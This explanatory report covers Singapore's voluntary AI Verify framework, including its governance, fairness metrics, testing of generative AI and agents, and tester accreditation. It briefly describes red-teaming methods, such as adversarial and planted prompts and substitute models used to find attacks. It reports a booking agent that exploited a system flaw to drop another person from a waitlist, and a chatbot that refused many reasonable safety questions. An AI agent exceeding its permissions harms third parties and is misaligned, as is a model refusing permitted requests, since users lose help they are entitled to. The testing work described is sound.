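# AI Verify: Singapore's voluntary, government-backed testing of AI systems

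## What is AI Verify, and why did Singapore choose voluntary testing?

AI Verify is a testing framework and a set of software tools that companies use to test their own artificial intelligence (AI) systems against eleven principles of AI governance, including transparency, fairness and human oversight. No law requires companies to use it. Two Singapore government bodies launched it as a pilot in May 2022: the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital economy, and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which administers the country's data protection law. The AI Verify Foundation ("the Foundation"), a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, has run it since June 2023.

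A company runs the tools on its own computers, so its model and data stay in house. Much of the work is paperwork. For each principle, the company goes through a list of process checks and provides documents showing that it followed a stated practice, such as a written policy on what it tells customers about its use of AI. For a few principles, it also runs software that tests the AI system or its data, for instance to measure whether errors affect one group of people more than another. The tools then produce a report, with no pass mark, that the company can show to customers, business partners or regulators. In a slide deck from late 2023, *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance*, IMDA explained that AI Verify does not certify systems and is a way for organisations to demonstrate their own claims.

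IMDA designed the tools for traditional AI, meaning systems that classify, score or predict, such as a model that flags suspicious bank transactions. An update in May 2025 extended the framework to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content and includes chatbots. AI agents also take actions with little human supervision. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA and the Foundation believe agents bring new risks because they can reach sensitive data and change their environment.

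Testing is part of a wider activity called assurance, which means assessing an AI system and giving others evidence of whether they can trust it. A company can attempt this itself or hire a testing firm. Accreditation formally recognizes that a testing firm is competent to do a defined kind of test. The Foundation began accrediting firms in 2026. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, which describes the scheme, disclaims any guarantee that the systems those firms test are safe.

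### From guidance to testing

Singapore's government advised companies on AI for some years before it offered them a test. A discussion paper of June 2018 led to the Model AI Governance Framework, which the government released at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019 and revised a year later. The second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), is voluntary guidance for private organisations that deploy AI at scale. Its two principles are that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should be "human-centric", putting people's well-being and safety first. The PDPC turned these into recommended practices in four areas: internal governance, the degree of human involvement in decisions, data and model management, and communication with the people affected.

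The World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), a self-assessment guide, came out alongside the second edition. The Forum wrote it with IMDA and the PDPC, and more than 60 organisations contributed. Its questions, which come with suggestions, include whether the company has defined a clear purpose for the AI and whether the staff who work with the system can interpret its output and detect bias in the data. The guide recommends considering a person in the loop where human judgment would significantly improve the decision, as with a price recommendation for a million-dollar commodity bid, and leaving people out where reviewing each decision is impractical, as with an airline's forecasts for spare parts. Companies could ignore whatever did not apply to them.

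This guidance described good practice but gave companies no standard way to show others that they had followed it. A customer could not tell a careful set of answers from a careless one. The PDPC also did not expect outsiders to inspect the systems routinely, and it stated in the second edition that an algorithm should be audited only at a regulator's request, as part of a forensic investigation.

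The government launched AI Verify to address that gap. *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article about the launch on the OECD's AI policy site, describes voluntary self-assessment as "a start" and argues that, as AI spread, the industry needed to show objectively and verifiably that it was using AI responsibly. Josephine Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, announced the pilot in Davos on 25 May 2022. IMDA and the PDPC called it a "minimum viable product", a version with just enough features for early users to try out and criticise.

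The official announcement, the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), names ten participants that had already tested the product or commented on it:

- the technology companies AWS, Google, Meta and Microsoft
- DBS Bank and Standard Chartered Bank
- Singapore Airlines
- NCS, an IT services company in the Singtel group, in a joint entry with the Land Transport Authority, a government agency
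- two smaller AI companies, UCARE.AI and X0PA.AI

The AI Verify Foundation's current account, *AI Verify Testing Framework*, adds another company, Basis.AI. It is harder to establish how much each organisation did, because the ministry's wording covers anything from a full trial to a few comments. At least one company did more than comment; in a partner statement published by IMDA, it recalled trying an early version of the software on a transport project in April 2022. Almost every organisation on the list builds AI, sells it or uses it in business, and none is a consumer group or trade union.

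### Why testing came before law

In its 2022 background paper for the launch, *Background on Singapore’s AI Governance Work*, the ministry now called MDDI presented voluntary adoption as the government's way of balancing innovation against trust. The reasons for the choice come partly from official statements and partly from outside observers, and they differ in kind.

Officials mainly justified voluntary testing by saying that methods of testing AI were still immature. The ministry called testing "an emergent space" in the launch announcement, and the pilot's design supports that description. It covered only eight of the eleven principles, chosen partly by whether open-source tools or established methods already existed. The software handled common models that classify or predict from tables of data, had limited support for images, and might not work with models much larger than two gigabytes.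 IMDA also set no thresholds for systems to meet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, an analysis by a data protection think tank, attributes the lack of thresholds to how quickly AI, its uses and the methods of testing it were changing.

A year later, in a press release of June 2023 that Microsoft reprinted as *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, IMDA argued more openly that technical tools and standards have to be ready before regulation can be effective, and that most of them were still under development. By the end of that year IMDA was describing hard regulation as "premature" in its slides. In *Governing AI* (2025), an Ethos article for public servants, the government added that any rules it imposed had to be practical and enforceable. If a statute requires an AI system to be fair but nobody agrees on how to measure fairness, a company cannot know whether it complies and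 a regulator will struggle to prove that it does not.

This explains well why AI Verify has no pass marks, but less well why the law doesn't require testing, because AI Verify relies mostly on documents. A law could require a company to write a risk assessment, or to tell people that it uses AI, before the science of testing matures. Where testing methods are immature, they also make voluntary tests just as unreliable as compulsory ones. The choice of a voluntary scheme therefore needs further explanation, which the economic reasons provide.

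One of these is investment. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the government regards AI as a key to developing the economy and has avoided heavy regulation for fear of stifling innovation and investment. IMDA made a similar but more cautious point in the June 2023 release, warning that overly restrictive rules on open-source models could hold back innovation by hindering collaboration and access.

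The other is Singapore's size. In the think tank's reading, Singapore expects to be a "price-taker" in AI regulation, a country that adapts to rules made elsewhere because it is too small to set them. This is an outside interpretation, not a government statement, but legal scholars have reached a similar one. *Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) points out that Singapore is a small jurisdiction that imports most of its technology, and that holding off on binding rules may help it avoid a direct clash with the United States, the European Union or China, which each regulate AI differently.

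In January 2020, the month of the Model Framework's second edition, a leaked European Commission paper drew attention to the prospect of binding AI rules. Drafts of an EU law with effects beyond Europe followed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, these events influenced thinking in Singapore. The PDPC kept its voluntary approach but acknowledged that AI would face closer oversight, and work began on what became AI Verify. One stated aim of the pilot was to help companies bridge different countries' frameworks. IMDA aligned the principles with those of the EU and the OECD and began mapping the tests to established frameworks abroad. A company might then gather its evidence once and reuse it in several markets, which gave AI Verify a purpose whether or not Singapore passed its own AI law.

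These reasons will not last equally long, so it matters which carried the most weight. Testing methods are immature, which is a reason to wait, but that reason weakens as they improve. A small, open economy will still want investment and have to live with other countries' rules long after that. Officials have not ruled out a general AI law. In June 2023 they had no current plan for one, but they described their work on tools and standards as laying the groundwork for effective regulation later. In January 2025 they were still monitoring whether such a law was needed.

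### Regulator and promoter

Allen and colleagues call the Singapore approach "quasi-regulation". They place it between co-regulation and direct regulation by law, on a scale that starts with industry self-regulation. They take their definition of quasi-regulation from the legal scholar Jerrold Soh and two co-authors. It covers arrangements outside formal regulation through which a government influences businesses to comply. Under the same definition, the common name for this is soft law, a rule that has no legally binding force but "which is intended to influence conduct".

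The label fits the Model Framework, which is a set of recommendations from a government body. It fits AI Verify slightly less well, because companies in the pilot chose their own benchmarks, and IMDA and the PDPC said they were not trying to define ethical standards. The government was mainly trying to influence whether companies tested and documented their systems at all. Still, the process checks do contain a view of good conduct, since asking for evidence of a risk assessment suggests that a responsible company would have done one.

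IMDA, which exerts this influence, took its modern form in 2016, when the government merged several predecessors in telecommunications, computing and media. Allen and colleagues describe it as both a development agency and a regulator. They cite its founding statute, under which its functions include promoting research, electronic commerce and, "where suitable", self-regulation in the industry. Its legal brief thus includes a preference for voluntary measures. IMDA combines the two roles in the website text around *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), where it writes that, "as a regulator", it wants an environment in which businesses thrive and consumers have protection.

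The PDPC is less of a separate check than it may appear, because Singapore's data protection act designates IMDA as the PDPC. In 2020, Tan Kiat How was both IMDA's chief executive and the PDPC's commissioner.

Allen and colleagues think this double role has probably helped. Separate divisions within IMDA handle the two kinds of work, and the combination suits a government that seeks consensus with industry before it acts. An agency that also supports companies can presumably persuade them more easily to try an unfinished test and report what went wrong. The drawback is that an agency with a duty to help an industry grow has some reason to keep its tests easy, and outsiders would have little way to notice because the scheme has no pass marks. Neither the legal scholars nor the Future of Privacy Forum reports a case of IMDA weakening a test to please a company, so the concern is based on the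 agency's structure rather than its conduct.

### The Foundation

On 7 June 2023 Teo announced the launch of the Foundation, and IMDA released the AI Verify software as open source. Anyone may now use, inspect and build on the code, for example by writing a plug-in that adds a new test or a report for a particular sector. IMDA opened the code because testing methods were still immature and it did not think it could develop them alone. It wanted researchers and companies elsewhere to contribute.

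Seven "premier members" were to set AI Verify's strategic direction and development plan: IMDA itself, Aicadium, IBM, Microsoft, Google, Red Hat and Salesforce. More than 50 general members joined without that role, including Adobe, DBS, Meta and Singapore Airlines. The premier members represented fewer than seven separate interests, because Aicadium belonged to Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, and Red Hat is a subsidiary of IBM.

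IMDA's launch release described the Foundation as a neutral platform for collaboration. Companies that build AI know a lot about how to test it, and a test that none of them would run would be of little use. But Google and Microsoft had already advised on the original design, and as premier members they gained a say over the future of tests that might one day apply to their own products. Aicadium had a different commercial interest. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, the company said it was committed to developing algorithm audits and third-party test laboratories, and a successful AI Verify would presumably create demand for both. Aicadium's endorsement now appears in AI Verify Foundation's *What Our General Members Say*, so the premier line-up has probably changed since 2023.

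The Foundation is a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA, according to AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation*. IMDA is also one of its founding premier members. Allen and colleagues thought industry partners would take a growing part while IMDA continued to lead. IMDA still leads, at least in public. Chee reports that when the Foundation's accreditation scheme approved its first five testing firms in October 2026, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced their names.

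## What does an AI Verify test check, and what can its report show?

The framework that AI Verify Foundation released in May 2025 sets out principles, which are broad aims such as transparency. For each principle, it lists the outcomes a company should achieve, the processes (practical steps) that lead to them, and the evidence that would show the company took each step.

For a bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the first outcome under transparency is that the bank finds suitable points to tell customers about the system, including its purpose, limitations and risks. The first process is to write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. A staff member then ticks "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add an explanation.

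A "Yes" here means only that the bank has a policy, and customers may not have received any information. Later checks under the same outcome come closer to testing whether they have. One requires evidence that the bank tells people which factors led to a decision and whether software made it. The outcome also has a loophole, because it applies only "where possible", for example where disclosure would not compromise the bank's intellectual property.

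The table below gives the number of checks listed for each principle on the AI Verify Foundation's site. The 2023 figures come from the foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), a sample report about a made-up company's credit-risk model.

| Principle | Aim | Checks in 2023 | Checks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People affected by the system get appropriate information | 8 | 15 |
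| Explainability | Users can assess what led to a decision | 1 | 1 |
| Reproducibility | The system performs consistently, and others can reproduce its results | 15 | 10 |
| Safety | The system does not harm people, especially physically | 9 | 17 |
| Security | Outsiders cannot access, alter or disrupt the system | 14 | 14 |
| Robustness | The system copes with attacks and unexpected input | 7 | 10 |
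| Fairness | The system does not discriminate unintentionally | 10 | 6 |
| Data governance | The company controls the quality and origin of its data | 4 | 4 |
| Accountability | Identifiable people answer for the system | 8 | 14 |
| Human agency and oversight | People can supervise the system and step in | 8 | 9 |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits people and the planet | 1 | 6 |
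| Total | | 85 | 106 |

Safety, transparency, security and accountability together now have 60 of the 106 checks, while fairness has six and explainability has one. Nobody adds these counts into a score, so they are not weights. They also depend on how the Foundation divides the material. Its PDF of the same framework, for example, has 13 checks for transparency and two for explainability. The drop in fairness checks is therefore weak evidence that fairness now matters less. The counts are a better guide to where a company will spend its effort, which is mostly on documenting how it manages its AI.

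### Process checks and technical tests

The loan policy is an example of a process check. In a technical test, software runs the model on data and measures what it does. The 2022 pilot had no checks for security, data governance or inclusive growth, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and it had technical tests only for explainability, fairness and robustness. All eleven principles now have process checks. For traditional AI, the technical tests still cover the same three principles, which together have 17 of the 106 checks.

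Some process checks also involve testing, but the company uses its own methods and files the results. To show that a model is repeatable, for instance, it runs the model several times on the same input. The 2023 checklist required at least 95% of the differences between results to lie within 1.96 standard deviations if the data followed a normal distribution. The current check is easier to apply to a chatbot, which may word the same answer differently each time, but it lets the system's owner decide what limits are acceptable.

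For the technical tests in the pilot, IMDA packaged open-source tools that developers already used. The explainability tool, SHAP, estimates how much each piece of information contributed to a model's prediction. Suppose a loan model gives applicants a 50% chance of approval on average but gives one applicant 80%. With only her income, the model would predict 70%, and with only her age, 54%. Income therefore adds 20 points if it is added first and 26 if it is added after age. SHAP credits income with the average, 23 points, and age with the remaining 7 points of the 30-point difference, calculated the same way.

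SHAP shows which factors a model relies on, but people have to judge whether it should use them. In the sample report, gender and race rank in the middle of the eight factors behind the credit model's predictions. Readers have to notice the use of race themselves, because the advice beside the chart deals only with whether to share the factors with stakeholders. It suggests grouping them into generic categories if the company wants to protect confidential information.

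The pilot's robustness test uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit to alter the test data in ways meant to change the model's predictions, then compares accuracy before and after. In the sample report, accuracy falls from 50% to 26%. The report calls the drop large and suggests remedies such as adding noise to the training data. It does not comment on the initial 50%, which is what random guessing would average on a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers.

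To test fairness, the pilot used AIF360 and Fairlearn, which compare a model's decisions and errors across groups of people. The current software, as described in AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, works on models that use images or tables of data. It still includes SHAP, along with two other methods that chart how predictions change as one factor changes. It can also blur images and measure how much accuracy an image model loses. In April 2025 the Foundation added Veritas, a set of fairness and transparency tests for financial institutions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

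### One loan model, several verdicts

AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Tests* explains that the fairness tests measure how a model distributes something of value, such as loans or medical help, among groups of people. There are many ways to measure this, and they can give conflicting results. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a loan. The model approves 270 of the 300 men who are creditworthy and 30 of the 200 who aren't. It approves 200 of the 250 women who are creditworthy and 50 of the 250 who aren't.

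| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate among all applicants | 300 of 500 (60%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Approval rate among creditworthy applicants | 270 of 300 (90%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |
| Approval rate among other applicants | 30 of 200 (15%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |
| Share of approved applicants who are not creditworthy | 30 of 300 (10%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |

A metric called disparate impact compares overall approval rates. Here, the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.83. The four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a common yardstick, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible bias. The rule comes from American hiring and is not an AI Verify standard, but IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) describes how one tester applied it to a job-screening tool. A bank that adopted the rule would find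 its model acceptable, but the same model would fail with a threshold of 0.9.

The bank could instead compare approval rates among creditworthy applicants only, a metric called true positive rate parity or equality of opportunity. The model turns down 20% of creditworthy women and 10% of creditworthy men, so a bank that tolerated a gap of five percentage points would call it unfair. But among applicants who are not creditworthy, women are more likely than men to get a loan, so the choice of metric can change which group appears disadvantaged.

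The overall approval ratio is a particularly poor guide in this case. A perfect model would approve exactly the creditworthy applicants, who are 60% of the men and 50% of the women. Its ratio would also be 0.83, so the ratio can't be used to tell it apart from a model that rejects a fifth of the creditworthy women.

Improving the model would not close every gap. Suppose the bank retrained it so that, for both sexes, it approved 90% of creditworthy applicants and 90% of the people it approved were creditworthy. It would then approve 30 of the 200 men who are not creditworthy (15%), but 25 of the 250 women who are not (10%). IMDA calls this the impossibility theorem of machine fairness, meaning that a developer can't optimise for all desirable kinds of fairness at once.

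Someone therefore has to choose, and in AI Verify the company does. The software includes a decision tree to help. IMDA suggests asking whether it is worse to approve a bad case or to miss a good one, and whether a person will review the model's decisions. The company also chooses which groups to compare. In the sample report, the company tests for gender but not race, although the model uses both. If the company considers the gap negligible and acceptable, the report recommends no further action.

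A fairness test of this kind also needs to include whether each applicant repaid or would have repaid. Banks usually learn this about the people they lent to, but rarely about the people they rejected. Wrongly rejected applicants, whom the test is supposed to find, are therefore the most likely to be missing from the data.

### What the report cannot show

The summary page of the sample report lists three out of three technical tests as run successfully. This means only that the tests finished, not that the system passed them. In one of them, the robustness test, accuracy fell by about half. Of the 85 process checks, the company answered "Yes" to 32, "No" to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24. For each principle with gaps, the report lists what the company has not done and the possible consequences, so a company that answers honestly can end up with an unflattering report.

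The pilot had no thresholds, but IMDA intended to collect some for particular uses as more companies took part, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* (2023), a primer the AI Verify Foundation issued a year later, still ruled out "pass or fail". The Future of Privacy Forum also notes that using AI Verify does not guarantee that a system is safe or free from bias. A "Yes" records that a document exists, and a good technical result applies only to the model, data and metric the company selected.

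The company usually does the testing itself, so that its model and data stay in house. This is a good reason to run the tests on the company's premises, but a weaker reason to have its own staff run them, since an outside tester could work there under a confidentiality agreement. The Foundation designed the software for independent testing as well as self-assessment, and it lists external auditors among the framework's intended users.

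As a safeguard against tampering, only an unmodified report generated by the software counts as an AI Verify report, so a company cannot delete an unfavourable page and still use the name. But it can choose easy test data beforehand, and a customer who sees only the report would struggle to detect this.

### Chatbots and other generative AI

In May 2024, the Foundation launched Project Moonshot, a separate toolkit for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and for applications built on them. A year later, it extended the framework's checklist to generative AI.

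Six of the 17 safety checks now apply only to generative AI. For one of these, a company documents how it prevents its system from producing illegal content. Others concern tracing where AI-generated content came from. A new transparency check covers whether the company tells users that they are dealing with an AI system and that there is no human behind the content for them to form a relationship with.

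Some of the safety checks also touch on more extreme dangers. The evidence for one check includes a pre-release assessment of whether people could misuse the model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear purposes. Another calls for evidence that includes a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable. The company decides what counts as unacceptable. The technical test for explainability applies only to traditional AI, and the Foundation acknowledges that it may be impossible to explain how a "black box" model arrived at an output.

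Moonshot offers two kinds of test. In a benchmark, the software puts a fixed set of questions to the system and marks the answers. One of the Foundation's examples is a true-or-false question on whether nasi lemak, a coconut rice dish, is Indian. In red teaming, people or software probe the system for weaknesses and adapt their approach to its replies. A tester can automate this by using another language model to write hostile prompts, score the responses and try again.

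IMDA's starter kit of January 2026 is a voluntary manual for this kind of testing, and it draws on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, an earlier trial with companies. A draft from May 2025 covered four risks, as described in AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, and IMDA later added bias in decision making. The kit recommends a different set of tests for each risk:

- **Hallucination and inaccuracy.** Testers compare the application's answers with known correct answers or source documents. They also ask questions outside its subject to see whether it declines to answer.
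- **Bias in decision making.** Testers compare results across groups, as in the loan example, or change one detail that should not matter, such as the gender on a CV.
- **Undesirable content.** Testers measure how often and how easily they can obtain harmful or illegal content, and whether the application also refuses harmless requests.
- **Data leakage.** Testers try to extract sensitive information, such as customer records.
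- **Vulnerability to adversarial prompts.** Testers try to override the safeguards with instructions, either typed in directly or planted in material that the application reads.

These tests evaluate the application as a whole. The kit also recommends testing the application's components, because the final answer can be correct even when a component fails. For example, a chatbot might retrieve the wrong company document and still give the right answer.

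Each organisation sets its own "passing mark", as the kit calls it. IMDA advises setting it before testing, to avoid adjusting it to fit the results, and documenting any later change. It recommends tolerating no failures on known examples of the worst content, such as child sexual exploitation material. In other cases, a company can compare its application with human performance, similar products or an earlier version. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default threshold of 95% safe responses over a set of 1,600 prompts, but a single failure on a high-stakes matter still calls for investigation. The kit's guidance is more demanding than the 2022 pilot, though a company could still choose a lenient threshold for most risks and meet it.

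Small tests also miss rare failures. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If an application handles 200 independent prompts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. IMDA recognises this problem but underestimates how many prompts it would take to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. It estimates roughly 10,000, which would give only a 63% chance of seeing even one failure. About 92,000 would be needed.

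Marking the answers also introduces errors. A company may use a language model to mark them because people can't read thousands of replies, but IMDA warns that these models can be inconsistent and may, for example, give longer answers higher marks. It recommends that human experts check a sample.

### AI agents

Testing a chatbot mostly means checking its answers, but an agent can do damage while completing its task. Chee describes an agent that tried to book a gym class in Australia, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that only checked whether the agent could get its user into the class might have counted this as a success.

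In October 2026 IMDA announced a second starter kit, for AI agents, which covers how an agent reaches its result as well as the result. Testers examine which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and what decisions it made. They also check whether the agent took unauthorised actions or exceeded its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as government agencies and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

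AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists four steps in the kit: identifying risks, designing tests, analysing the results and activity logs, and continuing to monitor and retest. The logs matter because the final output may contain no trace of a forbidden action. But they record only what the agent did in the situations the testers created. To catch the gym agent before release, a tester would have needed both a practice booking system with a similar weakness and a clear rule about what the agent was allowed to change.

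## Who uses AI Verify, and what has testing in Singapore found?

A company can have ties to AI Verify without having tested a system. It may have advised on the design or joined the Foundation, which both take much less work than running the software or publishing an account of a test. The figures are also better for some kinds of involvement than for others.

| What organisations did | Best available figure |
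|---|---|
| Advised on or tried the first version | 10 named at the launch in May 2022 |
| Joined the Foundation as general members | Well over 100 in 2026 |
| Ran the AI Verify software | No official count |
| Published an account of a test | About 30 case studies by May 2026, from separate trials of generative AI |

The pilot that followed the launch attracted interest from more than 50 companies, including Dell, Hitachi and IBM, according to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*. IMDA does not say how many of them completed a test.

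The AI Verify Foundation started in June 2023 with more than 50 general members, according to the copy of the launch release on Microsoft's site, or more than 60, according to the newswire copy. It has since outgrown both figures. In 2026 it published statements from about 50 members with names starting with A or B, and its list from S to W has nearly 60 more. Many members sell AI testing, auditing or governance services, so membership partly measures how many firms hope to work in this market.

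Neither IMDA nor the AI Verify Foundation appears to publish a count of systems tested with AI Verify, and they may not have one, because anyone can download the software and run it privately. Among the Foundation's members, the bank UBS writes that it took part in the pilot test, and the software company Amdocs planned to build the toolkit into the services it sells, but neither describes a tested system or a result. The Foundation invites users to describe their experiences in a form, including how long testing took and what they did afterwards, but companies that gained little from testing have less reason to fill it in.

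### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The most detailed public evidence comes from a related project, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the Foundation and IMDA ran from February to May 2025. The pilot required an outside firm to do the testing and did not include process checks. Participants could therefore complete it without using the AI Verify framework, so they shouldn't be counted as users of the framework.

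AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the pilot's main report, describes how the organisers matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and the applications covered ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve applications were for internal users and five were for external users. Most kept a person in the loop. All had to be in use or on their way to launch.

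The testers examined whole applications, not just the underlying language models. According to the AI Verify Foundation, they did this because an application has to meet the standards of a particular setting, and because it connects the model to other data and software that can also fail. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes an application at Changi General Hospital in which a model reads colonoscopy and laboratory reports, extracts facts such as the number and size of polyps, and drafts a summary with a recommendation for follow-up. A general test of the model's medical knowledge would not show whether it leaves a polyp out of the summary.

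Deciding what to test was a substantial part of the work. Most deployers were interested in accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules of their own field, and content safety. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for unsafe content in applications open to the public. Testers mostly had to create their own questions, and many added hostile prompts or simulated unusual situations. The Foundation also recommended checking the intermediate steps, and IMDA's starter kits now recommend this too.

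Participants mainly relied on human reviewers and other language models to mark the answers, and they had to calibrate the models against human judgment. In a statement reported by The Straits Times, IMDA and the Foundation said that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS said in a comment published by the AI Verify Foundation that he found it easy to run tests and compute numbers, but hard to know which tests to run and what the numbers meant.

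These findings are lessons that practitioners drew from 17 volunteers. The pilot did not compare how many faults different testing methods found in the same application, so it can't show how much the human experts added. Still, the conclusion is plausible. If it is right, free software can achieve only so much by itself, because a small company can download a testing tool but may not have anyone who can choose suitable tests.

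### A road-safety chatbot

AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025) describes one test in some detail. An unnamed multinational insurer offered a chatbot on its website that gave driving advice to anyone, without a login. The chatbot searched a public document of about 200 pages for relevant passages and used a language model to write an answer from them. The insurer's main worry was that bad advice from the chatbot would harm its reputation.

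The testing firm, Verify AI, could see only the chatbot's final answers. It did not know which language model the insurer used, which passages the search had retrieved or what safeguards were in place. It tested the chatbot in three ways:

- **Questions the document could answer.** The testers cut the document into pieces and had a language model write about 10,000 questions from them. A second check compared each answer with the text, and simple software checked the citation.
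- **Other questions about driving.** About 100,000 questions dealt with road safety but went beyond the document, to see whether the chatbot invented answers, contradicted itself or refused to reply.
- **Attacks.** The testers trained substitute models to imitate the chatbot, used them to find promising hostile prompts, and then tried about 50,000 prompts on the real system.

The work took about 8 hours of the insurer's time and 38 hours of the testers', plus less than £1,000 in language model fees. These figures are low for a test of this size, but they exclude the development of Verify AI's existing tools, and the firm noted that the attacks required substantial infrastructure.

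Verify AI found that hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, were "frequent". It also found the rate of refusals "concerning", because the chatbot often declined reasonable questions about safety. Many of the errors in the chatbot's accuracy score were refusals rather than wrong answers. This matters to the insurer because loosening the safeguards might reduce refusals but let more wrong answers through.

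At least one published case therefore reports failures, although the company is anonymous. The case study gives no rates for hallucinations, refusals or successful attacks, and mentions no changes to the chatbot. Verify AI had enough data to estimate these rates closely. With 10,000 independent questions, the sampling margin of error would be at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence.

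A large sample does not correct mistakes in marking, however. If the judge wrongly labelled 5% of sound answers as hallucinations, a chatbot that never hallucinates would appear to do so 5% of the time, however many questions it answered. Verify AI used human reviewers and statistical checks to control this problem. It also had trouble confirming hallucinations and finding their causes without seeing the retrieved passages. If the search had found the wrong page, the insurer would need to fix the search, but if the model had misread the right page, better retrieval would not help. The firm recommended minimum transparency standards for audits of this kind, because outside testers can achieve less when they can't see how a system produces its answers.

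### What companies changed

Unique makes software for the financial industry. Its *AI Verify Foundation* describes how the testing firm QuantPi put Unique's investment research assistant through about 200 realistic tests in the pilot, including questions with typing errors and tricky wording. QuantPi and Unique measured the assistant's search separately from its answers, and experts in the field checked the language model that did some of the marking.

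The tests showed where poor search results led to poor answers, and Unique adjusted both the search and the prompts. Verify AI could not easily make this kind of diagnosis from final answers alone. But Unique's summary does not give scores from before and after the changes, so readers cannot check the improvement.

Standard Chartered also took part. AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) describes a tool that combines client data with the bank's market views to draft personalised emails for relationship managers to use. The accounting and consulting firm PwC measured how often the drafts contained unsupported or contradictory statements. It also generated several drafts for the same client and checked how similar they were.

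Andrews reports in *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives* that the bank was still piloting the tool that autumn while it applied what it had learned. That suggests the test influenced the product, although the bank did not publicly identify a fault it had fixed.

### From the pilot to the sandbox

In July 2025, IMDA and the Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It introduces companies to testers and gives them guidance. The two sides then agree on commercial terms and have three months to finish the test and write a case study. Unlike regulatory sandboxes in many countries, which let companies try a product under relaxed rules, the programme offers no exemption from the law. It also doesn't issue a certificate.

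The usual figure for its size, 30 applications, includes 17 from the earlier pilot. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) gives this total, spread across 14 sectors and 12 geographies, and lists the 13 pairs in the latest group. Md Nur, in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*, also counts the 30 from February 2025, when the pilot began. The number of organisations is smaller because some came back with a second application.

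One of them was Changi General Hospital, whose new application was a chatbot that junior doctors use to look up guidance on diagnosis, treatment and medication doses. The group also included an AI agent for hiring and a chatbot that gives children and young people early emotional support. Mistakes in these applications could do more harm than a badly worded email to a bank's client, so the sandbox has included some uses where testing matters.

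The public will learn little about how well the tested systems performed. The terms in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) keep test results confidential between the company and its tester unless they agree to share them with IMDA or another regulator. Participants publish the test design, the practical difficulties and the resources they used, but are not expected to publish the results. Participants can also choose not to involve regulators at all. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to let outsiders look for faults, and IMDA can still collect lessons about methods. But customers can't use the case studies to compare two products, and nobody can calculate from them how often the tests found a serious problem.

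Thirty applications would also not be a representative sample, because each has to add something new to what IMDA and the Foundation already know, for example by covering a new industry or type of risk. Selecting applications this way is sensible for developing testing methods, but it means the sandbox can't show how reliable ordinary AI products in Singapore are.

### Accrediting the testers

Participants in the pilot had asked for an accreditation scheme to make testing more consistent. Josephine Teo, by then Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced one on 18 May 2026. She said companies that want proper testing naturally ask whom they can trust to do it. The scheme, called the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, covers firms that sell technical testing of generative AI applications as a service.

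The AI Verify Foundation checks a firm's claimed testing services against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit. It also considers the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and whether its advertised business matches what it can do. The firm must commit to some business activity in Singapore, but pays no application or accreditation fee. It must apply for renewal after 12 months, which lets the Foundation update the requirements as testing methods change.

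On 14 October 2026, IMDA announced the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had been testers in the pilot or the sandbox, so the Foundation had some experience of their work. Md Nur had said that Advai and Ernst & Young were also interested, but neither was in the first group. The Foundation has not published how many firms applied or failed, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the criteria are.

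Ng Cher Pong said at the announcement that accreditation does not qualify a firm to test every type of AI system, AsiaOne reported. The Foundation also warns that an assessment covers a system at one point in time and excludes later updates. New kinds of risk and problems with connected third-party systems are also outside the agreed scope. A hospital that hires an accredited tester is still responsible for deciding whether its chatbot is safe enough to use.

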